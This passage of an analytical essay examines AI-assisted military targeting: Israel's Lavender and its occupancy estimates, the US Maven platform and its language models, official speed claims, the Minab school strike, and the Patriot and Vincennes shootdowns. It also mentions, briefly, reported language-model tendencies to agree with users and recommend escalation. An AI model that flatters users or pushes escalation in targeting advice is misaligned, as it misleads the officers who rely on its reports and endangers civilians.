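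Software did affect how well the allowance worked. According to +972 Magazine's Lavender investigation, a program estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of residents who had left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. But families who stay behind often shelter together, so half of the houses might be empty while 20 people crowd into one of the others. The estimate could be right for the neighbourhood and still let an officer with a limit of five bomb the house with 20 people in it. The sources said the army saved time by not watching the houses to check the numbers.

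In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that fits this description in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data included population figures for each of the 620 blocks into which the army had divided Gaza, and these figures matched a ten-year-old census. The files also recorded civilian movements and the cumulative number of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for. The army relied on phone-tower data to follow the evacuation, and Human Rights Watch warned that such data locates people poorly, especially after power cuts and damage to the network. An officer might wrongly conclude that a block was nearly empty because its residents' phones had run out of battery.

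Israel began bombing family homes systematically in the 2014 war, five years before the army set up its AI-based centre for producing targets. Power targets date from the same war. AI made it easier to link many people to their homes and to detect when they arrived, but commanders chose to attack them there instead of waiting until they were in a military building or in combat.

Software had little to do with the choice of bombs. An officer called C. said the army did not want to waste expensive guided bombs on unimportant people. An American intelligence estimate, which CNN reported in December 2023, put the share of unguided munitions at about 45 per cent. The other 55 per cent would be guided, which fits the army's claim of a majority, although it is hardly a "clear majority". Neither figure covers strikes on suspected junior militants separately, so they cannot confirm or refute what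 the three officers said about those strikes.

Automation bias may partly explain the 20-second reviews. B. said that they made fuller checks at first and dropped them once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. But officers can approve a list compiled by people just as carelessly. The remaining check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no female fighters, but it could not reveal that a man was a civilian. The 20 seconds covered only this check, and permission to bomb still depended on the separate estimate of civilian deaths.

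### What the software made possible in number

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in 2021 its new machine produced 100 a day. He was praising a project he had overseen and counting proposals, whose quality may have varied. But even if he exaggerated several times over, the increase was enormous.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in less than three days. If each name took one officer a full working day, a hundred officers working every day would need just over a year. An army could not have examined tens of thousands of people individually in the first weeks of a war, so without the software it would have had to strike fewer homes or choose them by a cruder method.

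The number of attacks rose too. The army reported hitting 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In four earlier operations between 2008 and 2021, it had hit roughly 100 to 190 a day. Software can't explain all of this increase, because about half of the targets in the first five days were power targets, which the army had been able to find for years. Others were rocket launchers, tunnels and armed groups.

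The 2021 operation also suggests that software alone could not keep the air force supplied with targets. Kochavi said the machine was already producing 100 targets a day then, yet intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that after ten days the air force had no targets of military value left. It did not run out in 2023, probably in large part because commanders had decided that the home of any operative, however junior, was worth bombing. That decision permitted many more targets, and the software made it possible to find them quickly.

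The supply of names also influenced how officers behaved. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later called this a serious decision and said that such decisions were not made at high levels. C. said that an officer who called off a strike simply moved on to the next target, because the system always had tens of thousands more. According to these accounts, commanders wanted a high number of attacks and "really shouted" for more targets. A long list could instead encourage officers to be more careful about each strike, because calling one off removes a substantial part of the army's plan when the list has 30 names but almost nothing when it has 37,000.

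Outside analysts disagree about how much the tools improved precision. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the journalists' account with the army's, cites the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that such systems serve to expand the number of targets rather than refine the choice among them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron* credits the tools with transforming precision as well as tempo.

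The army also told the Washington Post, according to The Jerusalem Post, that the tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a process led by people more accurate. This could be true of individual strikes even if the tools increased the total harm. If software cut the share of strikes on the wrong person from 20 to 10 per cent but raised the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000, the number of wrong strikes would rise from 20 to 100.

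To test its claim, the army would need to know whom its strikes killed. In earlier wars, after attacks on people, it checked whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The six officers said that, to save time, the army dropped these checks for junior militants whom AI had marked, and that they often didn't know whether the target was dead.

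## Maven and the time from detection to strike

Israeli officers need other programs to turn a name from Lavender into a strike. The Maven Smart System, by contrast, puts most of the kill chain on one screen, from the first detection to the damage check. American forces used it in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and officials credit it with much of the pace of the strikes. The officials' figures mix several kinds of speed, and nearly all come from people who built the platform, bought it or command its users.

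### From drone video to every command

Project Maven grew out of a $120,000 demonstration. Kraus writes that a start-up used the money to train a model that put a white dot on drone video whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy defence secretary was impressed and approved the project in April 2017.

Early users saw the detections in whatever video software they already had. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, the project's first chief, wanted a single map on which an officer could click a dot, take its coordinates and target it. He had hoped Google would build it, but after its employees protested, Google did not renew its contract. Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped bring to Afghanistan in 2011.

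The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. Two years later it used the platform to find Russian equipment for Ukraine. The corps called the locations it sent the Ukrainians "points of interest" rather than "targets", so that the United States would not appear to have entered the war. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

All American combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as space, now use Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO bought its own version in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Pentagon figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps extended access to all its units, including the reserves (Terrill,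 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Many of these people do work unrelated to strikes. Marines file routine situation reports through the platform, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes plans to add supply chains and budgets. The number of users therefore shows how much the armed forces depend on the platform, but it is a poor measure of how many people choose or check targets.

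### From data feeds to the damage check

The platform first joins data feeds. CSIS reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Before the platform existed, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. Cukor says they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His percentages are surely rough, but they suggest that joining the feeds would save a great deal of time even without AI.

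Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around each potential target. A person checks each label and accepts or rejects it. One Army officer described accepting them in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), he had been sceptical at first and had little insight into why the software had flagged each object.

A program called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes weapons for each accepted target. It considers the type of munition, the flying time and the position of friendly troops, among other things, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The user sees a ranked list of options and can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

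The platform sends the request up the chain of command for approval. Probasco (2024) stresses in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that this follows the Army's accepted doctrine and order of decisions. After approval, the platform can send the fire mission directly to the artillery's software. Analysts watch the result through the sensor feeds and store their damage assessment on the same platform.

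Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In September he said the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. With fewer transfers, people mistype fewer coordinates but also have fewer chances to re-examine a target, so a wrong label accepted early on may reach the commander without anyone questioning it again.

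### What the language models add

The computer-vision models are narrow AI, but the platform now also includes large language models, which Palantir supplies through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes three of the tools, based on unpublished company documents. Maven Threads works on documents users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build functions that run on a language model.

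Such tools let an analyst ask a question in plain English instead of searching databases. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, says the models can also take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help work out what an enemy intends. Terrill cites officials who say the platform processes about six million pages of text a day.

Accounts differ on whether the language models find targets. In Bateman and Manson's interview, Manson says the models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find targets through computer vision. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites BBC sources who say that language models helped to identify potential military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Both accounts can be true, because a language model can help to pick out targets from objects that another system has detected. For example, a detector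 might mark 400 lorries, and a language model that has processed intercepted radio traffic might then suggest which six belong to a missile unit. That suggestion would strongly influence which lorries an officer looks at.

A platform with this language-model layer is no longer purely narrow, because the same model can summarise a prisoner's statement, compare fuel figures, draft a plan and write a computer function. Users will also think of tasks that its developers never tried. This makes the model harder to test than a tank detector, which can be scored on a fixed set of images, because testers can't list every question that 100,000 users might ask. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than a box around the wrong object. For example, the model might summarise an intercept stating that a convoy "may have been near" a missile brigade as a one-page report stating that the convoy belongs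 to the brigade. The officer reading the report would see a clear sentence and have no reason to open the intercept.

GZERO Media reports that the known weaknesses include invented facts, bias, and tendencies to agree with the user and to recommend escalation, and that the US military lacks sufficient fixes for any of them. Palantir says it has added AI agents to check a step of the targeting process that it doesn't manage, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. The check is useful to the extent that the agents catch mistakes people miss, and the company's statement doesn't establish that they do.

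The models can also change while the rest of the platform stays the same. Anthropic's Claude did this work first. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over limits on Claude's use. The BBC's sources, cited by TVN24, say Pentagon staff kept using Claude throughout the dispute, including for operations against Iran, and past the end-of-August deadline for removing it. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have replaced Claude without disrupting operations. But what testers and users learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to the new models.

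People still start the searches, accept the detections and approve the attacks, so none of this puts a general-purpose agent in charge of a strike. But the language models affect what those people read before they decide.

### Who supplies the figures

The best-known figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform's targeting functions. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise, according to the Department of War, and now takes place three times a year. Soldiers find and identify practice targets, rank them and assign them to firing units, first in simulation and eventually with live rounds.

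Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and reported that about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study leaves out operational details because the system is in use, so readers can't check whether the two groups did the same jobs. The 2003 cell faced an enemy who was hiding and shooting, while the soldiers using the platform worked in exercises. They also relied on people elsewhere to label images and maintain the algorithms.

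Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first live test, in which an algorithm found an inflatable tank standing in the open and a Marine missile system hit it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said the "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in that test and less than one minute by 2024. In MeriTalk (2024), he describes software identifying potential targets and soldiers then passing them digitally to a shooter. The time of less than one minute therefore seems to cover the handover of a target, not the search, the decision to attack or the weapon's flight.

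Palantir makes the largest claims. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Sankar compares planning for the 2003 Iraq war with planning for the war in Iran.

| Claim | Who made it | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a cell of over 2,000 | Soldiers, officials and contractors, in Probasco | Customer and suppliers |
| Target pass cut from 743 minutes to under one | Deputy commander of the corps, in Army Times | Customer |
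| Eight or nine systems merged into one | Pentagon's AI chief, in CSIS | Customer |
| Work of hours or days done in minutes | No named source, in Sandboxx | Unknown |
| "Days and hours down to seconds" | Head of Central Command, relayed by Bateman and Manson | Customer |
| Targeting ten times as fast with computer vision, and five times faster again with language models | Unnamed NGA official, in CSIS | Customer; NGA also produced the vision models |
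| 1,000 targets a day before language models, 5,000 with them | Manson, in GZERO Media | Journalist; original source not given |
| One person in two weeks replaces 50 to 100 people over six months, for twice as many targets | Sankar, March 2026, in Democracy Now! | Maker |
| One person in four hours replaces 50 people over two weeks, for 1,000 strikes in a day | Sankar, later in 2026, in Clubic | Maker |

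Sankar's two statements don't fit together well. Six months of work by 50 to 100 people is 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks, while two weeks of work by 50 people is 100. Both estimates were for about a thousand targets, so his estimate of the old workload fell by a factor of at least 13 between the two interviews. He may have had different kinds of planning in mind. In March he also spoke of making soldiers "superhuman", which he measured by the volume of planning. None of the figures in the table measures how many targets were right.

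The claim that hours have become minutes is plausible for parts of the process. Stanley says commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with detections already marked. Fewer figures are available for whole strikes. In one case from Ukraine that Manson describes, the Americans identified what they took to be a mobile missile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. That was fast for two armies working together, but slower than the "single-digit minutes" that an American general set as a goal in 2000. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes that goal as long surpassed.

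### The pace of strikes in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before the platform existed. But Sankar says they also struck about a thousand in the 2003 war, after months of planning. He doesn't say how many days those strikes took, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a large force can hit many targets quickly without such a platform if its staff have prepared the list in advance, and that much of the platform's benefit may be in saving staff time.

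The first day was also exceptional. Terrill reports more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, so the next three days averaged about 330 each if the first-day and 96-hour totals are close to the round numbers reported. According to CSIS figures in Newsmax, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Stanley's total of 13,000 in 38 days averages 342 a day.

If the platform can really process 5,000 targets a day, it can handle nearly 15 times the average number that American forces struck daily, so the supply of proposed targets can't have been what limited the campaign. Aircraft, munitions and commanders' choices are likelier limits, and Stanley said the war had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. The totals also don't show how quickly forces struck newly detected targets, because officials haven't separated targets listed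 before the war from those found during it. Manson says that many of the targets were probably moving, and adds elsewhere that the first day's total was not due to AI alone.

### Why approval becomes the slow step

Suppose a strike takes 125 minutes. Staff need 60 minutes to find the target, 30 to identify it, 15 to choose a weapon and 10 to approve the attack, and the weapon flies for 10. New software then makes the first three steps ten times as fast, and language models later speed them up by another factor of five.

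| Step | Before | After a tenfold gain | After a further fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 60 min | 6 min | 1.2 min |
| Identify | 30 min | 3 min | 0.6 min |
| Choose weapon | 15 min | 1.5 min | 0.3 min |
| Approve | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Fly | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| **Total** | **125 min** | **30.5 min** | **22.1 min** |
| Approval's share | 8% | 33% | 45% |

The tenfold gain makes the whole strike only about four times as fast, because approval and flight take as long as before. The further fivefold gain saves another 8.4 minutes. Approval and flight would still take 20 minutes even if the software worked instantly.

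Approval now looks like the obstacle, although it has not become any slower. Cutting it from ten minutes to one would have shortened the time from detection to strike by 7 per cent in the original process, but in the last column the same cut shortens it by 41 per cent. A commander can shorten approval with an order, whereas reducing flight time means moving launchers or buying faster missiles.

The effect is stronger in sensor-to-shooter time, which armies often use to measure performance and which runs from first detecting a target to firing at it. If detection comes at the end of the search, this time falls from 55 minutes to 14.5 and then to 10.9, while the share spent on approval rises from 18 per cent to 69 and then to 92. By then, an officer whose superiors judge the unit by this measure can speed up almost nothing except the human decision.

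Some commanders expect people to have a smaller role in that decision. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that people always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, which would be true even if they had only one minute to decide.

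### GIS Arta and Chinese systems

GIS Arta speeds up a smaller part of the chain, the matching of reported targets with artillery. Ukrainian programmers developed it after the fighting of 2014. A scout or drone crew enters the target's position, and the software proposes which of the available guns, mortars or rocket launchers should fire. Press reports in 2022 said it cut this process from about 20 minutes to about one.

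The improvement is best compared with the "target pass" in Scarlet Dragon. In the hypothetical strike, cutting the choice of weapon from 15 minutes to one would reduce the total only from 125 minutes to 111, since people would still have to find and identify the target. But for a gun crew whose scouts can already see the enemy, assigning the target may be most of the delay. Ordinary optimisation can also match guns to coordinates. An army can therefore fire much faster without recognition software, and a simple program can put the same pressure on the officer who approves the strike.

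Far less is public about Chinese targeting platforms. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI in war, the official replied that it was very difficult to know what was in an enemy's mind. Chinese military doctrine describes using networks, big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them from several domains at once, a concept called multi-domain precision warfare. The doctrine is evidence of what the Chinese military wants, but it can't show how long a Chinese headquarters takes to approve a strike.

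American statements about Chinese progress also call for some caution. Manson says that American documents discussed military AI before Chinese ones did, and she suspects that officials partly invented the fear of falling behind to justify their own programme. She still sees some basis for the fear, because China can develop new systems quickly. But there are no Chinese figures to compare with the American ones from Scarlet Dragon, which are themselves weak.

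### More time to think or more strikes

Speed matters most against targets that move. A missile launcher may fire and leave within minutes. Sandboxx points out that a slow kill chain also gives the enemy more time to break it, for example by shooting down the drone that is tracking the launcher, and the crew then has to start again. Connecting many sensors also helps, because another drone can take over the tracking.

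Speed can also leave more time for judgement. Suppose the launcher in the invented strike stays in place for 40 minutes. The original process takes 125 minutes, so the launcher escapes however quickly the commander decides. After the tenfold gain, the strike takes 30.5 minutes, and the commander could use the remaining 9.5 to check the target again, nearly doubling the time for approval. An analyst who no longer spends 97 per cent of a shift gathering data could also examine each target more closely.

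CSET similarly argues that decision support could let planning staff work faster and with fewer people while maintaining quality and human judgement, and that it could shorten the 72-hour cycle in which the US military plans each day's air sorties. A shorter cycle would let planners use more recent information about who is near a target. CSET also warns that such uses bring new risks.

Commanders can instead use the saved time for more targets. Suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift and must check 1,000 targets between them. They have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 per target, if nobody takes a break. With 5,000 targets, they have 2.9 minutes for each. If two people must check each of the 1,000 targets, each person has 7.2 minutes per target. If one person checks each target but only six in ten proposals are sound, the reviewers must examine about 1,670 to find 1,000 sound ones,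 which leaves 8.6 minutes for each.

Fourteen minutes is much longer than the 20 seconds that officers in Gaza described. It may be enough time to compare several recent images of a launcher in a field, but it is less likely to be enough to find out who now uses a building, which can require calling another agency and waiting for an answer. Army leaders' stated goal for the platform is 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, twenty people working in parallel would have 72 seconds for each decision.

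Commanders can change these numbers by assigning more reviewers, checking lists before a war begins or accepting fewer strikes. Officials' public statements suggest that they value output more than review. Stanley presented 13,000 targets in 38 days as proof of what AI can do at scale, and Probasco records that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the platform, judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. GZERO Media reports that Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Kraus, reviewing her book, warns that more efficient targeting could lead to more strikes, including in places where they endanger civilians.

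This evidence is circumstantial. A country that starts a large war will strike many targets with or without new software, and officials may boast about numbers while their reviewers work carefully. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spend on each strike request and whether that time fell after the language models arrived. The Pentagon should be able to measure this because requests now pass through a single system, but officials have publicised the number of targets instead.

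The need for speed also varies with the target, and a single goal for decisions per hour does not account for that. A launcher that is about to drive off may justify a decision in two minutes. A building will still be there tomorrow, so detecting it quickly gives a commander no reason to hurry the approval of a strike. Its use may also have changed since someone put it on the target list, as it had at the school in Minab.

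## Strikes and shootdowns that went wrong

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. American intelligence had listed the site as military for years, and by 2026 the entry was badly out of date. No published account attributes the strike to a program mistaking the school for a military building in an image. It is disputed why no later check caught the outdated entry, and whether reliance on AI was one of the reasons.

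### How the school became a target

The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school stands on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, but American records still classed the location as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

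At least one intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, years before the strike, and wrote remarks about them. But the analyst entered the remarks in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which informs targeting, and that database kept the old label. Maven's great strength is joining data feeds, but nothing in the officials' account suggests that any of those feeds included the remarks.

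In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, reports that talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

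Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high at each stage. Repeated approvals add much assurance only when the reviewers check separate evidence. Five reviewers who each have an even chance of spotting an outdated entry will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time if each looks at separate evidence, but if they all read only the same database entry, the fifth approval adds almost nothing to the first.

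A civilian-harm review might have brought in separate evidence. The Biden administration built up teams to do these reviews after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways of attacking it. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams. Headcount across several of them fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, which the officials attribute partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning.

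The officials don't know whether a review would have saved the school. Even the old team could not have studied 1,000 sites thoroughly in a few days. But a two-minute internet search for each site would have taken about 33 hours of work, which is less than half a day for ten people and more than four working days for one. Such a search could have found the school's website.

According to the officials, some staff at Central Command believed that Maven was already doing part of this checking by flagging stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear why they believed this. Such a belief can do more harm than having no automatic check, because people have a reason to look for old entries when they know that nothing else will catch them.

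The missiles struck the two-storey building and its grounds. Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

### The death toll

The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a non-governmental organisation of judges and lawyers, gave the highest death toll, telling the UN Human Rights Council in March that the attack had killed at least 175 people. Iranian state media gave 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. On 9 April the prosecutor in Minab announced 156 dead, including 120 pupils. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran cited his count in its September report, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) also reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

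ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives a breakdown that adds up to the prosecutor's total: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The later counts differ by only one death, so 156 or 157 is the best available figure. The counts of children differ by three, possibly because some children at the school were not pupils there. Most of the pupils who died were boys by this breakdown, although many reports call it a girls' school.

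### People, software or both

In the days after the strike, critics blamed AI. In mid-March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) rejected that explanation, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They said the compound was a fixed site, of the kind analysts put on target lists years in advance, while the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had failed to notice the new walls in satellite images, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

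Albergotti's sources were right about where the error began, and no later account contradicts them. But much of his article describes how such targeting usually works and what reviewers "would have" done, instead of what anyone did at Minab. In the usual procedure, computer-vision software compares old and new images pixel by pixel only if a reviewer notices an anomaly and asks for the comparison. His claim that AI would have avoided the mistake depends on this comparison. It might well have revealed the new walls, but he could not establish whether anyone had requested it.

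The officials who spoke in September agree that people supplied the wrong label, but add that staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Albergotti's sources had mentioned such overreliance only as a future danger. The officials took part in the inquiry, so they are better placed than outsiders to know what staff said about their expectations. But they are anonymous, readers can't check their account against the report, and people inside a military command may prefer an explanation that puts some of the blame on a contractor's product and a politician's staff cuts.

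Palantir has an interest in clearing its software. Its spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. According to another source, Palantir added functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies reviewers may have missed, and these have already caught some anomalies. If the source is right, such a check was feasible, and staff had been counting on something that Maven either lacked or did less well in February. Palantir's account and the officials' are compatible, because the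 software could have done what the contract required while reliance on it still contributed to the deaths.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the compound next door. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that American forces had acted recklessly because they knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Shalev writes that the investigators had contacted Washington three times and got no reply.

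This finding is hard to reconcile with the officials' account. If confidence in the military classification was high at every stage, the reviewers may not have known of any substantial risk. The mission could answer that anyone who attacks based on an old entry without rechecking it knows that the entry may be wrong. The answer depends on what each reviewer saw and was told about the age of the intelligence.

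The mission also reports that the United States had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not verify it adequately. This is missing from the officials' version. The two accounts are compatible if a new tip reinforced the old label. But a recent tip would make the failure worse, because somebody would have had a particular reason to examine this building shortly before the attack.

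The Pentagon had still not published the findings of its inquiry on 27 November, more than three weeks after the midterm elections, according to ABC Color. Reuters had reported on 5 March that an initial review found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In May Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the inquiry linked the impact with an American strike, and in July Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week. By October the report had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to Hegseth had told staff they intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

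### Barisha and al-Qaim

AI apparently found the target of an American strike at Barisha, Syria, in 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book about Project Maven, most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

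The software seems to have worked correctly, since there was indeed a vehicle. Common measures of recall would count the detection as a success, because the software found something that human observers had overlooked. But a vehicle detector could not determine whether the people inside were reinforcements for al-Baghdadi or labourers on their way home, so the commander had to judge that in the middle of a raid. A detection can be dangerous at such a moment because it makes one object stand out from everything else on the road. The software may not have changed the outcome, since people might have noticed the car a few seconds later and attacked it anyway. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

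Even less is known about AI's role, if any, in an American strike in February 2024 at al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. The strike, part of a wave of attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, reportedly killed a civilian. That month Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets for the wave. But the military could not say whether AI had been used in the al-Qaim strike.

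Without that record, nobody can investigate the software's part in the death. An inquiry would need to know whether a program had flagged the building, what score the program had given it and who had accepted the detection. An army that doesn't record where it used a tool also can't show that the tool caused or prevented a mistake, which limits the evidence on military AI as a whole.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

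Air defence crews used automatic classification long before Maven, and official inquiries into two of their worst mistakes are public. The programs followed rules written by engineers rather than using machine learning, but the crews faced much the same difficulty as an officer who must accept or reject a detection today.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado was descending fast towards the battery, and the system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery also queried the aircraft's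 identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, and got no reply. The board thought the transponder had probably failed without the crew knowing.

The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming for their own radar and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it had no direct link to the headquarters that might have told the crew about returning aircraft. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

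On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the unit's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system had been set to automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired interceptors, which hit White's jet, without anyone in the crew deciding to shoot at that moment.

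The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It criticised the poor performance of the friend-or-foe equipment and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews had learned to trust the software, and it called for more human control. Its figures also show that friendly flights far outnumbered real missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000 would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The two friendly aircraft shot down made up 18 per cent of the 11 objects in this count that Patriots engaged, even though an error rate of about one in every 20,000 sorties sounds excellent for a classifier.

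### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Trusting their system misled the Patriot crews, but it would have helped the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

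The cruiser carried Aegis, which combines radar tracking with control of the ship's weapons. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared Aegis's recordings with what the crew reported. The recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might.

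The mistaken identification probably began when an operator reported a transponder code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to Fogarty, the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner took off, and so picked up the signal of a military aircraft there. Another sailor checked a list of airline schedules but missed the flight, which had left almost half an hour late.

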